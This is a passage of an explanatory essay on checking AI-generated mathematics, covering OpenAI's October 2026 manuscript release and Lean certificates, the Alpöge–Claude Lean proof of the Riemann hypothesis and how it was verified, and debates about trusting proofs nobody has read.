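The theorem at the other extreme states that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The written proof is 199 pages long. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a misleading definition is unlikely. A competent reader can check those nine lines quickly, and someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the Lean check.

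For many of the October papers, nobody had answered all four of Buzzard's questions by mid-November. He had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail and pointed out that nothing was stopping people from running them. Until someone runs them, a paper's Lean code is a good reason to investigate further but should not count as a finished check.

### Three withdrawals and a larger number of repairs

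OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, according to Buzzard.

This is some evidence that certificates are useful, but the count alone is weak evidence. The three withdrawals came from a single error, and more than half of the papers had no code. Even if errors were equally common in papers with and without code, a single error would more likely than not have been in a paper without code.

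The way Lean works is a better reason to think that a certificate would have helped. Lean's kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign, so an AI system trying to formalise the argument would have had to correct the error, find another route or give up. OpenAI would then have had a warning before publication, although the sign error could have stayed in the written paper if the system had found another route.

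Mistakes in the written papers seem to be common. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that referees proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, all of which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision, so these mistakes were less serious than the sign error. At least one of the preprints, on Kakeya sets in four dimensions, covers a result from the October release for which Xie found no formalisation.

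By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level. Readers can therefore expect mistakes in the details of these papers even where the main theorem is true.

The withdrawals also show how an error can spread when papers in the same release rely on one another. One of the most important October papers proves that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. It has no Lean proof and depends on two other new results from the release. Xie lists one of these, a number theory result about the prime 2, as also unformalised. A referee who finds no mistake in the 62-page paper has therefore checked only part of what its proof depends on.

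### Who does the checking?

Authors normally do some of this work for their readers by giving talks, answering objections and saying which steps they found delicate. Scholze went further by naming the theorem that worried him, so Commelin's team knew where to begin. The October papers list only "OpenAI" as their author. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, objects to this in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He is more troubled that the problems were already considered solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could check anything.

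Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned, in the repository's notes, of possible errors in results without formal proofs. Readers can tell from this warning which papers need more care, but not where in a 200-page argument to look.

Xie raises more specific doubts about some papers, based on a separate AI reading of the work on each problem. One paper, on the Kervaire invariant problem in topology, contains about 1,700 lines of calculations and comes with no code for them. Several of its statements are exact only up to an unspecified nonzero factor, yet a later test depends on signs. A topologist could use these doubts to decide what to check first.

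Lean cannot check who deserves credit, so readers also have to work that out. Xie found that a paper on charged particles moving near the speed of light uses an idea related to earlier work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning cites that work six times, but the paper never mentions it.

DeMillo and Lipton, who regard proof as a social process, accuse OpenAI of turning mathematicians into unpaid content moderators. They argue that whoever produces a result has to show why it matters, and that nobody has a duty to inspect a repository just because it exists. They are right about the duty, but specialists cannot easily ignore a claimed solution to the problem they are working on. DeMillo and Lipton themselves cite Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more insightful ones, so a release can have bad effects even on people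 who never open it.

A complete certificate shifts much of the work of checking from readers to OpenAI. OpenAI finds and formalises the proof, and readers only have to run the programs and check the formal statement and its definitions. For the many October papers without a complete certificate, readers still have to referee the whole paper. It would help if OpenAI said exactly which numbered theorem each piece of code proves, as it nearly did in August with its list of twelve results. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that compares a paper's definitions, lemmas and theorems with the Lean code to measure how much of the paper the code covers. Such a report for paper 194 ought to show that the main theorem is missing from the code.

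OpenAI says it released the papers to advance human knowledge and let others build on the results. It says it drew on advice from an independent group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study. It also promised to improve citations and exposition in future releases, and to fund workshops and conferences where people can study major AI-produced results. The workshop funding would pay for some of the work that DeMillo and Lipton complain about, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much it would spend.

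There is already some evidence that this work can be worthwhile. DeMillo and Lipton say that a manuscript is effectively useless if a graduate student cannot extract a new way of thinking from it. Xie used a lemma from an October paper on the size of three-layer logical circuits to obtain a lower bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers, three or more. The proof is to appear in a separate paper. If it is right, at least one of the October manuscripts has been useful to someone who read past the main theorem.

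AI systems could take over some of the checking, but they are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, that passed twelve rounds of AI checks. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places in the proof.

Qiu and colleagues tested AI systems on the narrower task of deciding whether a Lean statement matches the original mathematics. Their benchmark has 197 examples from 18 projects and excludes OpenAI's repository because it has no traceable development history. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7 per cent of the time. However, another OpenAI model had drafted the reference answers, and a person had reviewed only its low-confidence answers, so the score partly measures agreement between two related models.

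At that rate, GPT-6.1 Sol would misjudge about 50 of the 290 October theorems with Lean code. This estimate is rough because more than half of the benchmark's examples are mismatches, and the proportion among OpenAI's theorems may be much lower. The model also has to explain each mismatch it reports, so a mathematician could start by checking those explanations against the paper.

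## The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026: accepted as code before anyone could explain it

Checking OpenAI's October papers often meant comparing a paper with its Lean code. Six weeks after those papers came out, Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper, so mathematicians had to decide from the code alone whether to believe it.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, this function is the sum

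ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part ½. The zeros determine how closely the number of primes up to x follows the usual estimate. If Riemann was right, the error never grows much faster than √x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to 10¹², and the estimate misses by 38,263, while √x is a million.

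The generalised Riemann hypothesis extends the claim to Dirichlet L-functions, which are similar sums with weights that depend on remainders. For example, remainders after division by 4 lead to the sum 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. Its zeros show how evenly the odd primes are split between those with remainder 1 and those with remainder 3.

### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and a Lean archive that he had produced with Claude. The note announced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions. It described some of the ideas but did not contain a proof. Fukui gives the archive's size as 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines.

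Alpöge published only code because he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument and so could not write a proper account of it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that a machine-written account ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge considered it slop and thought it would be wrong to post it. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½. He felt unable to delay publication any longer until he understood the proof, and promised to write it up later. He also mentioned, without explaining it, a constraint on the timing that he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership.

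Claude's earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis failed but produced a related new result, which Anthropic handled differently. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined that work to understand it while Claude and another employee formalised it in Lean. In November, the code came out before any person had examined the proof in this way.

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Alpöge is a respected number theorist, so his claim deserved more attention than most. But his word was weak evidence that the proof was correct, because he wrote that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. Scholze, by contrast, had found the argument for his liquid theorem himself and knew where it was delicate. Almost all the trust in Alpöge's claim therefore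 had to come from Lean.

### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who is also editor-in-chief of a number theory journal, began checking the archive the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, had these results by that evening:

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
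| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | All accepted | About 18:17 |
| Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted | 19:05 |
| Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted | 21:19 |
| Compare the theorems with a separate file of statements | All five match | 21:19 |
| Run lean4lean on the compiled files | All accepted | About 21:55 |

Dozens of other people also compiled the archive. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, they all got the same export file, so everyone was testing the same proof.

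Sutherland compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, but that alone would not have been enough, because this version still had the bug that let Trail of Bits display a nonsensical proof with blue check marks. Nanoda is a separate program written in Rust, so it does not share that bug.

Sutherland ran `#print axioms` on the five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms. He also confirmed that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files he had used were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. Without this second check, he could have missed a change to Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, because the theorem would have looked the same.

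Members of the Lean community then wrote a challenge file that contains only the statements and imports only Mathlib. The tool comparator and a similar function in con-leche confirmed that Alpöge's code proves those statements.

The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes and contains almost 1.5 million declarations. Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean hit its step limit on five files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of inductive type in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it, and by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof.

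Four months earlier, Lean's kernel and nanoda had both accepted Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and the verified checker con-leche did not exist yet. If Alpöge had released his code then, acceptance by those two programs would have justified much less confidence.

Claude also helped with the checking. It wrote con-leche under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to run his checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also used Claude Code when he independently repeated the main checks. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all of them passed. Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and the commands, so anyone with a computer that has about 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on the same file. Otherwise people would have to take Claude's word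 for the results, which would be a serious weakness.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered each of Buzzard's four questions and certified the statement and the proof, with no journal or referee involved.

The kernel's result would have been the same no matter who submitted the files. Fukui adds that nobody can tell from this case whether dozens of people would have lent their computers overnight to an unknown author. Alpöge's reputation could not show that the proof was right, but it probably helped get the proof checked so quickly.

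### A statement older than the proof

The theorem that all these programs checked is Mathlib's own statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Slightly rearranged, it amounts to this:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The trivial zeros are given by −2(n + 1) for n in ℕ, which includes 0, so they are −2, −4, −6 and so on.

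The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has one there as a side effect of its definition. Fukui recounts that Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem in an early version of the statement, which did not exclude 1. If the accidental value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and Lean's Riemann hypothesis would have been false. An AI system could then have disproved the Lean statement without disproving the Riemann hypothesis itself. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll worked out that the value is about −0.98, and the present statement excludes 1 anyway.

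*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work behind these definitions. Loeffler and Stoll also used the theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem that primes occur in every arithmetic progression whose first term and step have no common factor. Mathematicians have known this theorem since the nineteenth century, so proving it in Lean is a good test of whether the definitions are correct.

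All this happened before Alpöge had a proof, so neither he nor Claude could make the statement easier to prove, and the people who vetted it had no stake in any particular proof. The classification of finite simple groups had no statement vetted in this way. For the Riemann hypothesis, a sceptical number theorist can ignore all 17 million lines and read one definition and the parts of Mathlib that define the zeta function.

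People were now doing by hand much of what Elliot Glazer had imagined a website doing for proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Fukui argues that the real referees of Alpöge's theorem were the people who had written and vetted the statement years earlier. The comparison is fair if limited to what the theorem means, because they never saw the proof.

Sutherland also gave people a way to avoid relying on Mathlib's zeta function. According to Fukui, he used separately formalised theorems of Robin and Lagarias to connect Alpöge's result to inequalities about whole numbers. Lagarias's inequality is that, for every whole number n ≥ 1,

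σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · log Hₙ,

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.3. Lagarias proved that the inequality holds for every n exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Someone who doubts that Mathlib has defined the zeta function correctly can read this statement instead, which needs only divisors, fractions, exponentials and logarithms.

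### The statements about Dirichlet L-functions

The rest of Alpöge's claim has no such history. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the archive, shows that all the archive's claims are in two files. One defines four further statements, and the other proves them along with Mathlib's statement. Three of the four are about Dirichlet L-functions and are the archive's own.

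The general one is that, for every Dirichlet L-function, any zero whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a guide to the statements, tests what happens without each condition. The word "strictly" turns out to be essential. Take the L-function that keeps only the odd terms of the zeta function:

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) ζ(s).

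The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1. This equation has infinitely many solutions with real part 0, including s ≈ 9.06i, so a statement that allowed real part 0 would be false. Number theorists often consider only primitive characters, whose L-functions have no extra factors like this one, but some of those L-functions still have a zero at s = 0. Artificial Wasteland proves in Lean that both kinds of zero exist.

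Nobody could have proved the false version, just as nobody could have proved Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem. A statement that excluded too many zeros would be more dangerous, but this one excludes only those outside the strip between 0 and 1, as number theorists usually do when they state the hypothesis.

Fewer people have vouched for the L-function statements. The certification of 21 November covers the Riemann hypothesis and does not mention L-functions. According to Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean groups had certified only the Riemann hypothesis as of 26 November. Sutherland's comparison included all five theorems, but its challenge file copied the L-function statements from the archive, so for those it could show only that the code proves what the archive states. Rubinstein has published an explanation of why all five theorems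 match what number theorists mean by the two hypotheses.

The remaining risk seems small. The statements take about twenty lines and use only Mathlib's definitions, so a number theorist who knows Lean can read them in one sitting. Still, someone who uses the generalised hypothesis is relying on a few readers who looked at its statement after the release, while the statement of the Riemann hypothesis had years of scrutiny beforehand.

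The name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" can also mislead, because some mathematicians use it for a wider family of functions that includes Dedekind zeta functions and automorphic L-functions. Alpöge's theorems cover neither, though he expects the method to extend further.

### Masullo's 940 pages

On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another claimed proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo in ordinary mathematical prose. The work took twelve years, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026).

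In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described the draft as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a number theorist whose judgement Vakil trusts, had been studying it for months, and it was "so far looking good". They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to more people before announcing anything. Alpöge's release changed their minds, and Vakil asked readers to check the draft, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

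About eight hours later he added an update, which Torres quotes. Several people had contacted him about problems they had found in the proof with the help of different AI models.

Masullo's draft had started the day with better support by the usual standards of mathematics. A leading expert had spent months on it, its author could explain it, and anyone in the field could read it. Alpöge's proof had none of these advantages, but mathematicians accepted it instead a day later.

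The comparison is a little unfair to Masullo, who had not finished the draft and was still incorporating Conrad's comments. The reported problems may also be repairable. But months of expert reading had missed problems that other people found in an afternoon, so a favourable opinion from one excellent reader is limited evidence for a proof of this length. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture had recognised this when they declined to certify it.

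AI systems helped in both cases, but people could rely on them to different degrees. When an AI model reports a problem in a prose argument, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the problem is real. Nobody had to judge Claude's reasoning this way to accept the Lean proof.

### From 17 million lines to 112,827

Cutts (2026) estimates in *AI is turning math into a science* that reading the original archive at the speed of ordinary English prose would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days, or over 13 working years.

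On 25 November a much shorter Lean proof of all five theorems appeared, which Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic had produced with Claude. It has a compact edition of 112,827 lines, about 76,000 of them code, and a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The compact edition is less than a hundredth of the original's length and only about a quarter longer than the code of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, although Mathlib now supplies more of the background than it did then.

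Rubinstein and Sutherland tested the new version within days. Its statements are identical to the originals, it uses only the standard axioms, and all six checkers they ran through comparator accepted it. Rubinstein's run took five hours. He ran it without comparator's sandbox because his cluster did not allow it, but Sutherland ran the same test inside a sandbox and got the same result.

Mathematicians had already accepted the theorem, so the shorter proof could not add much to their confidence in it, but it did make reading feasible. At Cutts's rate, 112,827 lines would take about 24 working days, although reading Lean for understanding is far slower than reading prose. Fukui quotes a warning from Sernau's repository that "No mathematician has read it through".

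The shortening also shows that the length of an AI-generated proof is a poor measure of how difficult the mathematics is. More than 99 per cent of the original lines were unnecessary, and removing them took five days.

### How far anyone understands the argument

The overall plan of the proof is fairly clear. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into one hard estimate and two better-understood steps that use it. The simplest version of the estimate concerns this quantity:

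G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The terms after the sum cancel its expected size, so G measures how irregularly the primes are distributed.

Each nontrivial zero of the zeta function adds a wave to G whose height grows like y raised to the power of the zero's real part. If every real part is ½, the waves together move G at most about 0.05√y away from log 2π. A zero with a larger real part would add a wave that eventually grows far beyond that range.

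It is therefore enough to show that G does not rise much faster than √y. Alpöge's proof does this for weighted combinations of such sums, over intervals from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y. An upper bound is enough because a wave that is too large must sometimes be positive. The bound rules out zeros to the right of the line with real part ½. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each nontrivial zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are no nontrivial zeros on the left either. Lean has checked this part of the argument separately, with the bound as an explicit hypothesis.

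Hardly anyone can explain the estimate itself. Alpöge started from a method that Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. The method counts each zero as many times as it repeats. If a polynomial of degree d vanishes m times at each of N points, then mN ≤ d, so N is at most d/m. A polynomial with a large m therefore gives a strong limit on the number of points.

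Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times over. The proof imitates it with theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. It applies a chain of about √X theta lifts to handle primes up to X. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length, which he gives as one example of tens of steps that amazed him. He admits that he knows little about some of the functions involved, and that his account of those parts partly paraphrases Claude's.

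People began writing guides almost immediately. Rubinstein produced a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. He restricts the argument to the zeta function and writes it in the language of classical number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen numbered hypotheses but does not fully prove any of them, so readers have to rely on the Lean proof for the rest.

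Other efforts are also incomplete. Fukui mentions a preliminary note by Robin Zhang and a section-by-section reading of the compact edition that Naskręcki had AI agents prepare, which no person had yet refereed. On 24 November Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, a public collaboration open to any mathematician, partly to produce a proof that people can read.

It is uncertain how long that will take. Alpöge expects the argument to become much shorter, probably soon. Torres reports a more cautious view from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks it will take years to extract the ideas. Filippo Nuccio, who worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

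On the day of the release, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were and placed the Riemann proof last. Tao put a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu first because they had written it for human readers. It shows that a frictionless fluid can develop infinite speeds with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster's similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations came second. Tao considered its strategy clear, since it starts from an approximate numerical solution and proves that an exact one lies nearby, but the paper still needed proper writing.

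The ranking measures how much of each proof people could learn from, not how certain the results are, since all three have Lean proofs. Tao found some comfort in the Riemann proof having a human author who can help explain it. Readers of OpenAI's October papers could not count on that help.

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich had described nearly this situation in 2023, in *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*. He imagined that AI might produce "a million-line, dense, incomprehensible proof" of the Riemann hypothesis, and called this a nightmare scenario in which people like him would spend the rest of their lives trying to understand it. At the time he regarded it as distant science fiction.

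The real proof was 17 times as long as the one Kontorovich feared, and within five days there was a version of it about a ninth as long. In a footnote, he wondered whether the scenario was unreasonable anyway, because another AI system might explain the proof in terms people understand. Rubinstein's guide is an early attempt at this, and its thirteen unproved hypotheses are a list of what mathematicians still need explained.

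## Arguments about trusting a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 before anyone could explain its proof. Several critics think such a proof deserves little trust, or isn't a proof at all. Most of their arguments are older than AI-generated mathematics, and some began as replies to quite different proposals.

### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against a movement to prove computer programs correct. They held that people believe a theorem because mathematicians read its proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. Nobody would do this for a formal proof that a program works, they argued, so such proofs could not earn the same belief. They also objected that real programs change constantly and have complicated specifications.

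Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, answered the paper the same year in a *Letter to the Editor*. He credits it with excellent observations but thinks a few red herrings led to some wrong conclusions about verifying programs. He also objects that it offered only a choice between a reasonable approach to engineering that ignores verification and an unrealistic view of verification held only by its most naive supporters. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proof is social and reply that formal verification can make collaboration easier. The Liquid Tensor Experiment supports their reply, since Lean let about fifteen people share the work on a proof that few of them understood as a whole.

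*The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits the argument now that AI agents write programs. People understand less of their own software, so they need some other assurance that it works, and the agents also make verification less work. Mathematics has changed in a similar way. The 1979 paper compared formal proofs with proofs that a community had read closely. Many of OpenAI's October papers have no such readers, so without a certificate their proofs would often go unchecked.

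DeMillo and Lipton, who wrote the 1979 paper with a third author, nevertheless apply its thesis to those papers. They regard a proof as a message to other mathematicians and conclude that an unreadable one "fails to function as a proof at all". In their view, a certificate conveys only one bit of information, whether the proof was verified.

The kernel's answer is roughly a single bit, but a single bit can be worth a lot. In information theory, its value depends on how uncertain people were beforehand. If a claim seems equally likely to be true or false, a reliable answer supplies one bit of information. If people are already 99.99 per cent sure, it supplies about 0.0015 bits on average. This is why the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem gave mathematicians so little information about whether the theorem is true.

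The answer can also settle other questions. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". DeMillo and Lipton point out that such a theorem remains valid whether or not the hypothesis is true, and that nobody goes through the literature removing the "if". But once the hypothesis is proved, the conclusions hold too. Lagarias's inequality about the divisors of whole numbers became a theorem this way, and people can use it without reading any of the 17 million lines.

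DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that the definitions behind truly interesting theorems would never settle, so formal provers would always report failure. They dated their paper 18 November 2026, by which time Lean had already accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. Alpöge released his proof two days later.

Their concern about definitions is stronger when a subject is new. Euler's formula says that the vertices, edges and faces of a solid satisfy V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler did not have the concepts to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians argued for another hundred years about which solids the formula covers. A kernel would have rejected any proof that covered all of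 these solids, but mathematicians would still have had to choose a definition. The Riemann hypothesis did not have this problem, because mathematicians had long agreed on what it means.

They also propose a practical test, in which a company would present one result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the floor. Alpöge would probably have struggled on the day of his release, because he had not mastered much of the mathematics. Masullo could have explained his 940-page draft, but people found problems in it that same day. The test would show whether someone can explain a proof, which is a poor guide to whether the proof is correct.

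The social process of reading and refereeing can also leave a proof's correctness unsettled for over a decade. Fukui gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki, who posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory, in 2012. In 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a gap that they thought no small change could repair, and Mochizuki rejected their reading. The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the proof in 2021 after refereeing, with Mochizuki excluded from the decision. Most mathematicians still do not accept it. Nobody has formalised the argument, so the case does not test Lean.

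### Understanding as the purpose of proof

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston made the best-known case that mathematicians want more than correct answers. He judged mathematical work by whether it helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He also thought the reliability of mathematics does not come mainly from formal checking. His example was Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts came to believe from its high-level ideas long before they could check the details. They were right about the theorem, but the proof they believed had a gap that took a year to close.

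Thurston was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote him often forget this. He was defending a human style of mathematics, full of insight and short on written detail, and had never seen anything like an AI-generated proof. Jaffe and Quinn complained in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had steered the discussion away from the reliability of the written record. A Lean certificate provides much of that reliability but almost none of the understanding Thurston wanted.

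Many mathematicians share Thurston's priorities. Emily Riehl said on Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete* that if a proof doesn't explain why its conclusion holds, mathematicians will look for another that does. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) warns that an AI-generated proof may pass every formal check and still be "strangely unsatisfying". Readers of the blog Computational Complexity were asked in 2026 whether they would be satisfied with a Lean proof of P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of computer science, that they could not understand. Hales cares more about whether mathematics is consistent and reliable enough for science and civilisation to depend on.

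Aryal found that AI-written proofs save less length by reusing lemmas than Mathlib's proofs do. An author can shorten a proof by stating a lemma once and using it repeatedly. To see how much shortening was possible, Aryal compared proofs with versions that spell out every such step where it is used. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73 per cent of the possible shortening, and AI-written ones achieve 31 per cent. The gap is smaller, 86 against 55 per cent, among proofs that don't call Lean's automatic tactics. A useful lemma often contains an idea that works elsewhere, so a proof that makes little use of lemmas probably gives readers fewer ideas they can reuse.

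In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics, and that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution. They discuss the philosopher Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would doom mathematics, because people invent new concepts and methods while they search for proofs.

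A Lean proof gives people more to work with than Rav's oracle would, because it contains a full derivation. Anthropic has already shortened the derivation, and Rubinstein has used it to write a guide. It is an open question whether mathematicians will learn as much from such material as they would have by finding the proof themselves.

Weatherall and Wolfson also reject what philosophers call the Standard View, that an ordinary proof justifies a theorem because someone could in principle formalize it. They argue that logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so formal correctness is a by-product of good reasoning and not its source. But they agree that formal and mathematical correctness normally go together. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

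People disagree partly because they need different things from a proof. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, describes Tao's thought experiment about a cancer treatment designed by AI. The treatment has passed its clinical trials and comes with a certificate of correctness, but nobody understands how the AI found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it, and critics replied that a dying patient would obviously accept. The patient only needs the treatment to work, while a researcher who wants to develop the next one needs to know why it works. Likewise, a mathematician could cite the Riemann hypothesis if Lean had checked a proof of it, but would need to understand the proof to adapt its method.

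People who confuse these two needs can make false claims about the proof. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) criticises a joke by the astrophysicist Angela Collier about someone announcing a 250,000-page AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that neither they nor anyone else could check. The machine-written account that Alpöge chose not to publish was that long, but anyone with a suitable computer could check the Lean proof he did publish, even without understanding it.

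### Do people have to take Lean's word for it?

Whether an unread certificate counts as a proof depends partly on the definition of proof. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition from about a century ago, in which a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Alpöge's archive easily meets this kind of definition, but almost nothing in a mathematics journal does. Nesterov calls the idea that mathematicians work by Hilbert's definition a convenient lie.

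The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want a definition of proof closer to practice. They say that proofs have justified mathematical beliefs because people could understand and share them. A proof gives a reader reasons that do not depend on anyone's testimony, since in principle the reader can check it alone.

In an earlier paper, *Proofs for a Price*, De Toffoli (2024) explained that shareability is a matter of degree. She allowed proofs that rely on large computations or on many people who each understand a part, but excluded a valid argument with as many steps as there are atoms in the universe, which an alien might grasp but could never pass on to people. The original Riemann archive is very hard to share, though nowhere near that extreme. The 112,827-line version is easier to share, so by her standard the proof has improved since its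 release. A good written account would be easier still.

Duede also co-wrote one of the best arguments for trusting unread proofs. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) ask whether a computer can give people mathematical knowledge, or only the sort of evidence that a scientific instrument provides. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken raised this question in 1977 by proving the four colour theorem with a computer that spent over a month on 1,834 graphs. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that people knew the theorem only empirically, because they had to assume that carefully written programs are reliable.

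Duede and Davey side with another philosopher, Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning uses it without testing whether memory is reliable. The grounds for the lemma are still the mathematical reasoning, which memory only preserves. Appel and Haken understood the reasoning their program carried out and could have followed it step by step, so they could rely on the program in the same way.

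Nobody can follow how a language model reaches an answer, so even a long record of right answers would give people only a good reason to expect the next one to be right. But if the model writes a formal proof, people can check it with a proof checker whose every step they understand. Duede and Davey conclude that people can then have mathematical knowledge of the theorem, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read and nobody knows how the model found it.

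So a person could know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without having a proof in the sense that De Toffoli and Duede prefer. The two positions conflict only if an unintelligible proof can't justify belief at all, and Duede and Davey give good reasons to think it can.

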